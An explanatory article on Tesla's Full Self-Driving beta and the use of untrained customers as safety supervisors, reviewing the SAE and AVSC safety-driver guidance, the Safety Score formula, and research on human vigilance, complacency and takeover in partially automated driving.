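# Untrained customers as safety supervisors of beta AI systems

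## What it means to have customers supervise an unfinished system

In a public beta, ordinary customers use a product that its maker calls unfinished, and their use helps to test it. The practice is old in software, where a failure usually means that the user loses some time or data. Tesla, the American electric carmaker, brought it to city driving in October 2020, when it sent the first version of "Full Self-Driving (Beta)" to a small group of owners. Full Self-Driving, or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes along a route the driver has chosen, while the driver watches and corrects its errors. Companies that sell software agents have since released previews on similar terms, but FSD is the largest and best-documented case.

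The first release added lane changes off the highway, turns at intersections and steering around other vehicles. In notes preserved in Teslascope's *Release Notes*, Tesla warned owners that the software "may do the wrong thing at the worst time" and told them to keep their hands on the wheel. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had promised to begin with "expert & careful drivers." Engadget's *Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' beta releases to some drivers on October 20th* (2020) noted that he did not explain how the company would choose them. Axios' *We're all guinea pigs for Tesla's latest self-driving tech* reported that within days some of the chosen owners posted videos in which their hands were not always on the wheel.

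In the same week, the industry coalition Partners for Automated Vehicle Education (PAVE) said that using "untrained consumers to validate beta-level software on public roads" was dangerous and broke with existing guidance and industry norms. Its members included Ford, General Motors and Google's self-driving unit Waymo, as Carrier Management (2020) reported. These companies were Tesla's competitors, and developers that employ professional test drivers bear a cost that Tesla was avoiding. Professionals don't always do the job well either. Axios pointed out that a month earlier prosecutors had charged an Uber safety driver, a person employed to monitor a test vehicle, with negligent homicide after the car killed a pedestrian.

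### Buyer, supervisor and source of data

An FSD customer fills three roles that a conventional test program keeps separate. The customer buys the option, which cost $8,000 in October 2020, with an increase to $10,000 due the next week. The customer also supervises the system, as the last protection against a wrong turn or a missed pedestrian. Finally, the customer supplies data, because the car sends recordings to the manufacturer, which uses them to improve the software. In a conventional program, the company pays the supervisor, its engineers decide what data to collect, and customers buy the product years later. Jake Fisher of the testing organization Consumer Reports, quoted in the International Business Times, said of a later version that consumers were "paying to be test engineers."

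The roles of customer and supervisor can conflict. A buyer has paid to do less of the work of driving, and every intervention (braking, steering or otherwise overriding the system) means doing some of that work again. An owner who is curious whether the car will manage a difficult left turn has a reason to wait and see, which a supervisor should not do. The company also cannot tell a customer where to drive or when to stop.

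### Why a Level 2 label leaves the driver responsible

The engineering association SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, in a standard called J3016. At Level 1, the car either steers or controls its speed. At Level 2, also called partial automation, it does both, but the human must keep watching the road. From Level 3 upward, the system also watches the road. A human must still take over on request at Level 3, while a Level 4 car needs no human within set conditions and a Level 5 car needs none anywhere. Tesla classes FSD as Level 2. According to Fortune (2021), the driver of a Level 2 car must step in when the automation makes a mistake or face liability for the consequences.

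The levels describe how the maker divides the work between car and driver, and are a poor guide to how capable the car is. A system could complete a thousand trips without help and still be Level 2 if its maker requires a human to watch. Nebot and Berrio Perez, in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), use the informal term "L2++" for products such as FSD, which they write now performs the whole driving task on most trips. That claim is slightly loose, since J3016 counts monitoring the surroundings as part of the driving task, and the driver still has to do that. Two critics, Widen and Koopman, argued in *Do Tesla FSD Beta Releases Violate Public Road Testing Regulations?* (JURIST, 2021) that the beta was really a Level 3 or 4 system under test.

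### The release cycle

Tesla sends each new version to cars by wireless download, and customers then drive with it wherever they are going. When the car makes a mistake, the driver may intervene, or the car may crash. In October 2020 Tesla also gave testers a button for sending feedback and issued new builds every few days, according to Tesla North's *Tesla 2020.40.8.11 Software Update Rolls Out to FSD Beta Testers* (2020).

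Nebot and Berrio Perez give the clearest account of what happens to the recordings afterwards. They describe the industry's current methods in general, with Tesla as the main example. In the first of two training phases, a neural network learns to imitate competent human drivers by predicting from camera images how they steered and accelerated. Cars can collect this data while humans drive, so even an owner who never turns on the automation may supply it. The resulting model handles common situations well but rare ones poorly, because the recordings contain few examples of rare ones.

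The second phase concentrates on rare cases. Software selects events from the fleet that look useful for training, including moments when a driver corrected the system. These interventions mark probable errors without anyone having to label the video by hand. Engineers combine the selected events with simulated ones and retrain the model by reinforcement learning, which rewards outcomes such as wider safety margins, smoother driving and fewer interventions. They can then run the retrained model on fleet recordings and rank the paths it would have taken, without letting it control a car. Finally, they compress the model to fit the car's computer and send it to customers, who begin to supervise the new version.

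Before 2024, Tesla's FSD relied on thousands of lines of hand-written rules. Version 12 replaced them with a single network trained on the fleet's driving, so customers' behavior now shapes the product more directly than it did in the first years of the beta.

The cycle also makes the supervisor's job harder, because what someone learns about where the car tends to err applies to a particular version, and the next download may remove that error or introduce another. Tesla North observed that the bug-fix build of late October 2020 came with the same release notes as the build before it, so testers had to watch a changed system without a description of what had changed.

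### What a professional safety driver receives

SAE International first issued J3018, its guidance for road-testing prototype automated vehicles, in 2015. After the fatal Uber crash of 2018, it added much more guidance on safety drivers. The 2019 revision recommended classroom, simulator, closed-track and public-road training, two people in each car and limits on the time between breaks, according to Gardner Business Media's *SAE Updates Standards for AV Test Drivers*. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry program under SAE, gave the fullest description of the job in AVSC (2019), which covers how companies should select, train and oversee safety drivers. SAE International (2020) then committed to incorporating that text into J3018.

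| | Safety driver, as AVSC recommends | FSD customer |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Three years' licensed driving, no serious violation in that time, skills test, drug test, background check, interviews | Invitation in 2020, a driving score from 2021, payment alone since late 2022 |
| Training | Classroom, then a closed course with deliberate faults, then accompanied driving on public roads | On-screen warning and owner's manual; from 2024 a demonstration by sales staff |
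| Examination | Written and closed-course tests before any public road | None |
| Software changes | Briefing on updates and known limitations, at least daily | Release notes |
| Test plan | Set route or area, with road conditions and weather forecast | The customer's own trip |
| Crew | At least two people in early testing | One driver is enough |
| Hours | 15-minute break every two hours, written limit on working hours | No limit |
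| Afterwards | Debriefing with engineers | Upload of recordings |

AVSC wants the interviews to find candidates who are interested in new technology but "not naively confident" of it, and who expect it to fail. It also asks companies to monitor the driver with mature equipment that is not itself being tested, and it forbids the driver to use a phone, eat or wear headphones. In the first years of FSD, the car used a simpler check on customers, detecting their hands on the wheel by the slight resistance to its turning. Talbott, a law and policy specialist at American University, told Consumer Reports in 2021 that testing on public roads without driver monitoring made Tesla a "lone wolf" in an otherwise safe industry.

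The table deserves limited weight for two reasons. First, the guidance is voluntary and rests more on agreement among developers than on experiments. AVSC acknowledges, for instance, that no definitive research exists on shift limits for safety drivers. Second, the guidance does not apply to FSD, because AVSC's text covers only Levels 4 and 5. SAE International's *Guidelines for Safe On-Road Testing of SAE Level 3, 4, and 5* (2015) also left out Level 2, as did SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing* (2020), the revision of J3018 that appeared six weeks after the FSD release. The SAE guidelines that PAVE listed beneath its own statement are the ones for Levels 3 to 5. Tesla could therefore answer the coalition that the guidance, as written, did not cover FSD. The coalition's objection holds only if a customer watching beta software on city streets is doing a safety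 driver's work, whatever level the maker assigns, and it is hard to see much difference between the two when their tasks are described.

### From early access to the Safety Score

For almost a year, Tesla limited the beta to a small group, about 2,000 drivers by September 2021 according to *Only Safe Drivers Get Self-Driving*. It then added a button for requesting access to the car's screen and admitted owners based on a Safety Score from 0 to 100. Business Insider's *Tesla's new software update can grade your driving skills* reported that a week of favorable scores made a driver eligible, but Tesla did not at first say what counted as favorable. *Tesla Safety Score Beta Explained* (2022), an unofficial guide, listed the requirement in early 2022 as 98 or more.

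Tesla's *Safety Score Beta* gives the formula. It starts from a predicted collision frequency (PCF), the number of crashes to expect in 1.6 million kilometers, which Tesla estimated from 9.6 billion kilometers of fleet data:

PCF = 0.682854 × 1.023431^W × 1.127294^B × 1.019630^T × 1.001444^F × 1.317958^D

Score = 115.382324 − 22.526504 × PCF

W is the number of forward collision warnings per 1,000 kilometers. B is the percentage of braking time spent braking harder than 0.3g, and T is the percentage of turning time spent turning harder than 0.4g. F measures how often the driver follows less than one second behind another car at 50 miles per hour or more. D is 1 if Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system, shut itself off for the rest of a trip because the driver had ignored three warnings to pay attention, and 0 otherwise. The score is 100 when every factor is zero.

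Only D relates to supervising automation, since hard braking, hard turning and close following did not count while Autopilot was on. D also had little weight. A driver who was otherwise perfect but let Autopilot lock them out would score about 95 for the day, the same penalty as for braking hard during 2.3 percent of braking time. Because Tesla averaged the daily scores by distance, six perfect days and one such day, all covering the same distance, would give 99.3, comfortably above the reported threshold. The gate selected people who drive smoothly by hand. Smooth driving is a reasonable requirement for someone who may have to take the wheel suddenly, but it is weak evidence that they will notice when they need to.

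In November 2022 Tesla stopped using the score as a condition for access and opened the beta to every North American owner who had bought the option. Tesla still uses the score for feedback and insurance pricing. The current version, described in Tesla's *Safety Score*, gives an automatic 100 for distance driven with FSD engaged, so a driver who scores 80 by hand and uses FSD for half the distance gets a combined score of 90. A forced shutdown still lowers the manual part of the score, but nothing else about how well a customer supervises the system affects it.

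### From "Beta" to "Supervised"

In the spring of 2024 Tesla renamed the product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" and offered a free month to every US owner whose car could run it. Musk told staff to demonstrate it to customers collecting new cars. InsideEVs' *PSA To New Full Self-Driving Testers* described it as a Level 2 system that still came with a first-use warning that it may do the wrong thing at the worst time. Drivers posted videos of the system running a red light and heading into a road closed for construction.

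"Beta" describes the state of the software, while "Supervised" describes the customer's duty. The newer label makes that duty clearer and is a better fit with a name that suggests the car needs no driver. But the change also removed the notice that the product was unfinished from the name, just as Tesla was offering it to people who had never asked to test anything. The driver's responsibility did not change, and Tesla kept learning from customers' corrections. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) still includes a footnote saying that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the vehicle autonomous.

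Tesla counted 1.74 million active FSD subscriptions at the end of September 2026, up from 1.04 million a year before. This is only a rough guide to the number of customer supervisors. The figure includes everyone who bought the option outright, as long as the car is active (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla FSD 'subscriptions' hit 1.74M, counted the way Musk's pay package wants*), and some of those owners may seldom use it. But the count excludes free trials, and one subscription can cover several drivers in a household.

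Both the number and the kind of people who supervise FSD have changed. Since February 2026, new customers have been able to get it only by subscription, at $99 a month in the United States, and Tesla says that 75 percent of its new cars in North America were delivered with FSD in the third quarter, up from 55 percent in the second (Stumpf, *Tesla Says 75% Of New Car Buyers Subscribe To FSD*). In October, the car-rental platform Turo began letting Americans book Teslas with FSD, so the system can now be supervised by people who may never have driven a Tesla before (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla turns to car rental platform Turo for Full Self-Driving test drives*). Tesla now promises to remove the need for supervision in customers' cars in 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*). It missed Musk's target for wide release of the original beta,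 the end of 2020, by almost two years.

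## Why people miss the errors of a mostly reliable machine: theory and laboratory experiments

Customers who supervise Tesla's FSD watch a system that is nearly always right in order to catch its rare errors. Psychologists have studied this kind of task since the 1940s. In 1948 Norman Mackworth devised a simple version to test British military personnel. A pointer moved around a clock-like dial in single steps, and participants had to notice the occasional double step. The longer they watched, the fewer double steps they caught and the more slowly they responded. Psychologists call this fall in detection the vigilance decrement. Mackworth also found that shorter watches, breaks and feedback improved performance, as did amphetamines for a short time.

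The supervisor of a car is looking for a mismatch between what the car is doing and what it ought to do. That can be as rare as a double step on a dial, even though a city street offers far more to look at. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) summarizes an experiment in which Greenlee and colleagues had drivers press a button whenever they noticed a hazard during a 40-minute drive. Overall, people supervising a Level 2 system did about as well as people driving by hand, but their performance fell more steeply as the drive went on. They raised more false alarms and became worse at telling dangerous situations from harmless ones.

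### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why automation tends to leave people with the job of supervising machines. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers automate because they regard the human operator as unreliable. They then leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate, and add the task of checking that the automation works.

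Bainbridge argued, citing Mackworth, that even a highly motivated person can watch a source for only about half an hour if very little happens on it. Operators also will not closely monitor a system that has worked acceptably for a long time. Plant managers sometimes tried to enforce attention by making operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The early FSD check for hands on the wheel has the same weakness, because a driver can hold a steering wheel while thinking about something else.

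Taking over is also difficult. Manual skills, especially fine timing, fade without use, and the operator needs them when something unusual has happened and average skill may not be enough. The operator also needs a sense of what the process has been doing. The supervisor of a car has seconds to get one, whereas Bainbridge noted that plant operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do so.

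When a computer decides faster than a person and uses more information, the person cannot check each decision and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. FSD drivers have been in this position since version 12, which has no written rules for them to learn.

Bainbridge's paper is mostly argument, and it overstates one point. Mackworth found that detection declined, not that monitoring is "humanly impossible," as Bainbridge wrote. Her warning about training has held up better. The most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice in ordinary work. Tesla did the opposite and dropped its entry requirement as FSD improved.

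### A model of missed errors

The main irony can be written as a simple product:

unrecovered errors = system errors × share the human misses

Suppose, for illustration, that a car makes 10 dangerous errors per 1,000 miles and its driver misses 1 percent of them, or 0.1 per 1,000 miles. An improved version makes only 1 error per 1,000 miles. Someone who drives 1,000 miles a month now sees one error a month instead of one every three days, so the driver relaxes and misses 20 percent. Missed errors double to 0.2 per 1,000 miles, even though the car makes one-tenth as many errors.

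The improvement still helps if the share of errors the driver misses grows by a smaller factor than the number of errors shrinks. In this example, errors fall tenfold, so the improvement does no harm unless the driver misses more than 10 percent of them. Once the car makes fewer than 0.1 errors per 1,000 miles, it does better than the original car did with an attentive driver, even if the driver now misses every error.

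| Errors per 1,000 miles (illustrative) | Share missed | Unrecovered errors per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.1 |
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 1 | 20% | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 0.1 |
| 0.05 | 100% | 0.05 |

With these figures, improving the system can backfire only between 10 and 0.1 errors per 1,000 miles. Within that range, whether it backfires depends on how quickly people stop paying attention.

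In the model, all errors are equally dangerous and equally easy to notice. In practice, developers probably fix the conspicuous errors first, so a driver could miss a larger share of the remaining errors without becoming less attentive. The model also leaves out unnecessary interventions, which can themselves cause crashes. It compares one version of the system with another, so it can't show whether either is safer than a person driving without the system.

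### Complacency as divided attention

Automation complacency is monitoring an automated system less well than the task requires, typically because the system has worked well so far. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experiment to measure its effect on performance. Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. They kept the aircraft on course by hand and managed its fuel while an automated routine looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the routine missed. For some participants the routine caught a constant percentage of malfunctions, either high or low, while for others the percentage switched between high and low every ten minutes.

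After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine caught substantially fewer of its failures than people with the changing one. This supports the model above only indirectly, because the researchers compared constant routines with changing ones, and one of the constant routines performed poorly throughout. It does suggest that predictability itself makes people relax. If so, Tesla's frequent updates may do some good as well as harm, because people may watch a car more carefully when it has just changed.

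When Parasuraman and colleagues removed every task except monitoring, people detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. Bainbridge's account would not lead us to expect this. People can monitor a machine well for at least half an hour if they have nothing else to do.

This result is central to the theory that Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) drew from their review of the experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They argue that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated task for the operator's attention. A person with several things to do looks less often at the one that seems to be going well. This is usually a sensible use of limited attention, and it fails only on the rare occasions when the automation fails. The review found complacency in both experts and novices, and simple practice did not remove it.

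Drivers of Level 2 cars differ from the participants who did nothing but monitor, because they find other things to look at even though monitoring is officially their only task. In *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026) gave 34 people in a simulator no secondary task and still recorded long looks at the car's own display while the automation was driving. Their system was Level 3, which relieves the driver of watching the road, and the display showed information about the drive, but the looks were still a second demand on attention that the experimenters had not assigned. In a real car, passengers and a phone add further demands.

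### Drivers who looked at the obstacle and hit it

A team at Volvo Cars used a track near Gothenburg to test whether a car could cure complacency by making drivers look at the road. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) ran three experiments with 106 drivers, reported in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) later reanalyzed data from the 76 drivers in the second and third experiments, and described the method more fully, in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*.

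Each participant sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 that appeared to drive itself, while a safety driver in the back seat stood in for the automation. The car followed another at up to 70 km/h for half an hour. Then the lead car suddenly changed lanes, revealing either a garbage bag or an inflatable car about three seconds ahead. The object had also been visible for a few seconds shortly before, as the car came over a crest. The test car did not brake or give a warning.

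Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28 percent) hit the object while looking at it. All of them had received reminders whenever they looked away too often or for too long, and drivers generally did keep their eyes on the road. The researchers had also told them that the system could not handle everything, including some objects in the lane. Yet 95 percent of those who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the automation to act, and about three-quarters said that they had not realized they needed to intervene, or had realized it too late. The crash rate was similar for the inflatable car and for the bag, which a driver might reasonably decide to run over.

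Visual attention is still relevant. In the half hour before the obstacle appeared, 70 percent of the drivers who later crashed had paid relatively little visual attention to the road, according to an analysis by Tivesten and others that Pipkorn and colleagues cite. Slow responses to the reminders also predicted crashes. Inattention and misplaced expectation therefore went together, and the reminders corrected only the inattention. A system that tracks a driver's gaze can confirm that the eyes point at an obstacle, but it cannot directly detect that the driver is waiting for the car to deal with it.

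All the drivers who crashed reported high trust in the automation, and those who reported low trust generally responded earlier. But the researchers measured trust after the event, and someone who has just hit an obstacle has a reason to say they trusted the car to avoid it.

The researchers required 30 of the 76 drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, and these drivers reacted no sooner and crashed about as often as the rest. However, Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Hussain and others in which drivers reacted faster to undetected failures with their hands on the wheel. Holding the wheel may shorten the movement once a driver has decided to act, but it does little to help a driver who has not yet decided.

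### How long it takes to take over

Many experiments have measured how quickly people can resume driving, but most concern Level 3 systems, which alert drivers when they need to take over. *Highly automated driving* describes an experiment in which drivers had eight seconds after a visual and an audio alert to press a pedal, turn the wheel or push a button. That is plenty of time for the movement itself, since people warned five or seven seconds before an obstacle can take over in a couple of seconds. However, those given five seconds brake more often and have less time to check their blind spots.

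These figures are a poor guide to FSD because the most important errors are those the car does not detect. In these cases, the driver gets no warning and must notice the hazard, realize that the car is not responding to it, and then take over.

Lee and colleagues had 48 regular drivers make four simulated trips of about nine minutes each through a town, two by hand and two with a hands-off Level 2 system. Each trip included six situations in which a pedestrian or an oncoming car crossed, or might have crossed, the driver's path. Eye-tracking glasses recorded when drivers first looked at the hazard, and the simulator recorded when they first braked or steered. When a hazard became a real conflict, drivers looked at it equally early in both modes but braked or steered later with the automation on.

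| Hazard | First action when driving by hand | First action when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian from the left | 0.58 s before the conflict began | 0.39 s after |
| Pedestrian from the right | 0.02 s after | 0.66 s after |
| Oncoming car turning across | 1.64 s before | 0.59 s before |

The delay was between 0.6 and 1.1 seconds. At the experiment's speed of 30 miles per hour, a car covers about 9 to 14 meters in that time. People who were driving manually also tended to slow down or steer away before a pedestrian stepped out, while supervisors tended to wait until the pedestrian had done so.

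The conditions strongly favored staying alert. A possible hazard appeared about once a minute, and the researchers had told participants that the system could not detect or respond to any of them. Participants had no reason to expect the car to brake, so overtrust is unlikely to explain the delay. Some of the delay seems to come simply from not already being in control. Drivers using a capable system like FSD have a further reason to wait, because the car usually does brake and intervening at the first doubt is nearly always unnecessary.

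### Five commutes and a failure

Most experiments use a single session, which gives people little time to get used to a system. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), the 45 participants made the same 25-minute simulated commute five times, with a day or two between drives. None had used partial automation in a city before. The experimenters asked them to imagine driving home after a busy day and left a tablet with a quiz and videos within reach. Cameras tracked each driver's gaze and triggered a warning if the driver looked away for five seconds straight, or for a total of ten seconds in any thirty. These limits come from current United Nations rules and the protocol of Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating program.

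The car made no errors for 22 participants until late in the fifth trip. It then failed to respond to a 10 km/h sign and, 50 meters later, to a construction barrier across its lane. At 30 km/h, a driver had 5.8 seconds between the sign and the barrier, almost twice as long as the Volvo drivers had after the lead car moved aside. Nineteen of the 22 intervened only after passing the sign. Eight of those let the car come within 1.5 seconds of the barrier, a common threshold for a critical situation, and two hit it.

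Over the earlier drives, trust had risen and then leveled off. Participants spent about 20 percent of each trip looking away from the road. This share did not change significantly across drives, perhaps because the gaze warnings kept it from rising. Individual glances away tended to get longer up to the fourth drive, but the researchers did not test that trend statistically.

The tests differed too much to compare their collision rates, 2 among 22 people and 21 among 76. The 22 drivers had more time, and the barrier they faced was conspicuous. Even with a monitoring system built to current requirements, more than a third of them ended up in a critical situation after less than two hours of faultless driving spread over about a week and a half.

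### Do training, practice and warnings help?

Customers' lack of training matters only if training would make them better supervisors. The experimental results on this are mixed and depend on what the training consists of.

Explanation alone does little to prevent crashes. In the Volvo experiments, 16 of the 76 drivers received written instructions and 60 received detailed classroom training. The 30 drivers who had to hold the wheel were all in the classroom group, and they crashed about as often as the others. The experiments had no group without instructions, so the training may have prevented some crashes. But many drivers still waited for the car to act, even though they had more preparation than an FSD buyer receives and had received it less than an hour or so before the test. One reason to expect this is Bainbridge's earlier point that people remember little of what they learn in a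 classroom unless they also practice using it.

Experience of the system's limits looks more promising. Nkusi and colleagues gave their other 23 participants a car that handed back control five times on every trip, with four seconds' warning, in situations such as certain left turns or heavy rain. When the unannounced failure came, 15 of the 23 intervened only after the sign. Four of them reached the critical threshold, and one hit the barrier. Participants in this group reacted faster than those whose car had never needed help. A randomly chosen member of this group would be faster than a randomly chosen member of the other in about two cases out of three, though the margin of error runs from almost no advantage to more than four cases in five.

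This comparison is weaker than it looks. The researchers tested the two groups in different seasons and did not assign people at random. The second group reported lower trust even before its first drive, so some of the difference may come from who took part. The handovers were also announced, whereas an FSD customer mostly has to discover the system's limits by watching it go wrong.

One bad experience is unlikely to keep people watching a machine carefully. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, studied 40 people in a Level 3 driving simulator whose car swerved strongly toward the next lane for about 20 seconds at a time. Trust dropped at once but recovered fully while the car drove normally, and monitoring fell back as soon as the swerving ended. This suggests that the effect of a fright can wear off without a long run of good driving.

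A more direct remedy is to make the person drive occasionally. According to *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, experiments had already established that returning control to the operator from time to time prevents complacency. Bainbridge similarly suggested giving plant operators a short period of manual control in every shift, which would also keep their skills fresh. She advised against the other obvious method, artificial failures, because operators would stop trusting the system. It would be hard to persuade customers who pay to drive less to accept either method.

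Designers can also change what the driver sees. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Liu and He (2026) tested augmented-reality displays with 48 people in a simulator where the automation failed without warning. Their analysis suggests that the displays improved takeovers by making drivers more aware of the situation. However, such a display can show only the information the car has. It may reveal that the car has not registered a pedestrian, but the driver still has to look and notice that the pedestrian is missing from the display.

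Much of what helped participants in these experiments had more to do with working conditions than with knowledge. Mackworth's participants did better with breaks, short sessions and feedback, and Parasuraman's did better when they had no other task. The AVSC guidance for professional safety drivers covers most of these conditions, although it allows two hours between breaks, compared with Bainbridge's limit of half an hour. Employment does not guarantee attention, as the charge against the Uber operator illustrates.

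An FSD customer lacks both the instruction and an employer to enforce the rest of the AVSC standard. Researchers could test how much each matters by training one group to the standard, giving another the owner's manual, and exposing both to the same rare failure after weeks of reliable driving. None of these experiments made this comparison.

### What a laboratory leaves out

The longest of these experiments lasted less than two weeks, while FSD owners may use the system every day for years. *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving* reports changes in attention within ten-minute simulated drives by university students and staff, and cautions that such changes might take longer to appear in a real vehicle. Owners' attention might keep declining for months, settle after the first few weeks, or even improve as they learn which intersections their car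 handles badly.

Laboratory experiments also have to make errors more frequent than they are in real use, because no one can pay volunteers to wait for an error that happens once a month. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), participants in a driving simulator repeatedly overtook other traffic while the automation steered toward a motorcyclist it had failed to detect. People who experience this several times in an afternoon will start to look for it. Participants may partly expect even a single failure. In the faultless group of Nkusi and colleagues, long glances away became less common on the fifth drive, and the researchers suspect that participants expected something unusual in the last session. Laboratory figures may therefore understate how often real supervisors miss rare errors.

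Other features of the experiments may instead exaggerate how poorly people monitor automation. Nobody can get hurt in a simulator, and people appear to respond to danger when they perceive it. Ebinger and colleagues simulated higher risk with heavy rain, small swerves and a threat to withhold half of each participant's payment. Under those conditions, people monitored more and took over more often. Real danger on the road could have a stronger effect, at least until hundreds of uneventful trips make it seem remote. Experimenters also tell participants to keep the automation on as much as possible, whereas an owner who distrusts the car in the rain can drive it manually.

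An owner's motives are the hardest thing to reproduce in an experiment. Nkusi and colleagues recruited mostly young men, paid them €75 and lent them a system in which they had no stake. An FSD owner may want the car to succeed or be curious about what it will do. But the owner may also watch it more closely than a volunteer would, because the car is expensive and the owner's children may be in it.

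## Owners observed and interviewed while supervising on real roads

Google put untrained supervisors on public roads several years before Tesla released FSD. Its self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had a system that could drive on the highway and wanted people outside the team to try it. The trial began in the fall of 2012, according to Waymo's *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015). The volunteers were all Google employees, who used the company's Lexus cars for the freeway part of their commute. They merged onto the freeway themselves, settled into one lane and then switched the system on.

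Google told these employees that the technology was at an early stage and they had to be ready to take over at any moment. They signed forms promising to pay attention all the time, and they knew a camera was filming them. Crider (2020), reporting a later account by Waymo's chief executive John Krafcik, adds that the company threatened to take the car away from anyone who broke the rules. An FSD buyer has less reason to follow the rules, since no employer is watching.

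Many of the volunteers still did not pay attention. One turned around at 65 mph to search the back seat for a laptop. *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (Dave, 2017) describes videos Waymo showed to reporters, in which employees napped, put on makeup and played with their phones at up to 56 mph. Krafcik said such drivers would find it hard to take over because they had "lost contextual awareness." Bainbridge had described the same problem in plant operators. The volunteers liked the system, though, and told Google that their commute had become less stressful and tiring. One woman said she now had the energy to exercise and cook dinner.

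Google considered adding features to keep drivers engaged. Waymo cites a study in which drivers needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely, and another in which some took up to 17 seconds to respond to an alert. The company concluded that making people pay attention was probably as hard as making a car drive itself, so it chose to build cars that need no human monitor. It also wanted to serve people who cannot drive.

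These accounts are anecdotal. They omit how many volunteers took part and how often they looked away, and they disagree on details. Waymo dates the trial to 2012, while Dave reports that the company filmed the tests in 2013. Krafcik, who joined in 2015, told Dave that the company changed course a couple of days after the napping incident, but in Crider's report he says it ended the project after a few weeks. Waymo also benefits from the belief that supervised systems don't work, because it sells rides in cars without drivers. But when Google dropped the highway system in 2013, it gave up what Krafcik described as a quick way to get a product on the market.

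### Where Autopilot drivers look

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have since put cameras in ordinary drivers' cars and measured what Google had only described. Much of their work concerns Tesla's Autopilot on highways.

In *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021) examined 290 occasions when drivers switched Autopilot off without any emergency. Drivers looked away from the road for longer just before the switch, while Autopilot was driving, than just after it. With Autopilot on, their most frequent and longest glances away were down or to the center of the dashboard, for reasons unrelated to driving, and 22 percent of these lasted more than two seconds. A car at 65 mph covers about 58 meters in two seconds. Drivers did not make up for these glances with longer looks at the road.

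The comparison may exaggerate the difference. Drivers often switch Autopilot off to do something, such as leave the highway, so they probably watch the road more closely just afterwards than in ordinary manual driving.

*Visual attention and steering wheel control* (2021), a companion study by the same team, partly answers this objection because it also covered the moment when drivers switched Autopilot on. The researchers followed 16 Tesla owners on free-flowing highways to find out whether attention declines the longer the automation runs. They found that as soon as Autopilot was on, the owners looked down and at the center of the dashboard more, and the proportion of hands-free driving rose by 32 percent. Mackworth's vigilance decrement takes time to develop, so it cannot explain such an immediate change. Parasuraman and Manzey's account of competing demands on attention fits better.

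Looking away is only an indirect measure of danger. CleanTechnica's *MIT Study on Tesla Autopilot Users Highlights Eye Patterns* (2021) quotes the researchers' caution that nobody knows how much attention is enough when automation is on. A driver who looks down for two seconds on an empty, straight road may be judging the situation correctly.

### Why an earlier MIT study found drivers vigilant

Two years earlier, another MIT team had reached a much more reassuring result. In *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), Lex Fridman and colleagues reviewed 18,928 Autopilot disengagements and identified 8,729 "tricky situations" among them. Several reviewers assessed these situations and judged that the driver had anticipated or responded in time to every one. Rei's summary in *MIT Study* gives a breakdown based on a slightly lower count, in which drivers anticipated 90.6 percent of the situations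 and reacted quickly to 4.5 percent, with the remaining 4.9 percent classed as "other." Musk cited the research as evidence for Autopilot's safety.

The two results are compatible because Morando and colleagues recorded where drivers looked, while Fridman and colleagues recorded whether they acted in time. A driver can look at a phone more often and still look up before every difficult merge.

The earlier study was also limited because it looked for tricky situations only among disengagements. A situation entered the data only if Autopilot had switched off, usually because the driver intervened. If a car drifted toward a barrier and corrected itself without the driver noticing, Autopilot would stay on and the reviewers would never see the event. The method can therefore detect late interventions but not missing ones, where the supervisor fails to catch an error.

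Autopilot also gave its drivers plenty of practice at stepping in. According to Rei, the participants drove 323,384 miles, 34.8 percent of them on Autopilot. That is about 112,500 Autopilot miles, with one tricky situation for every 13 of them. Drivers who have to step in that often have little chance to become complacent. The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users* points out that the researchers themselves suggested Autopilot's imperfections might have helped keep people alert. If they were right, the result doesn't necessarily apply to a system that makes far fewer mistakes.

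The participants were not typical either. MIT lent cars to some of them after checking their criminal and driving records and training them more thoroughly than a dealer trains a buyer. It recruited others, who drove their own Teslas, partly through online forums. Edward Niedermeyer, who wrote the article in The Drive, argues that enthusiasts from such forums would have been on their best behavior in a study of their favorite feature. Niedermeyer is a longstanding critic of Tesla and acknowledges a poor relationship with Fridman, but that doesn't affect the account of how MIT recruited drivers. Fridman and colleagues also warned that their drivers were unusually comfortable with technology, and that problems might emerge over longer periods.

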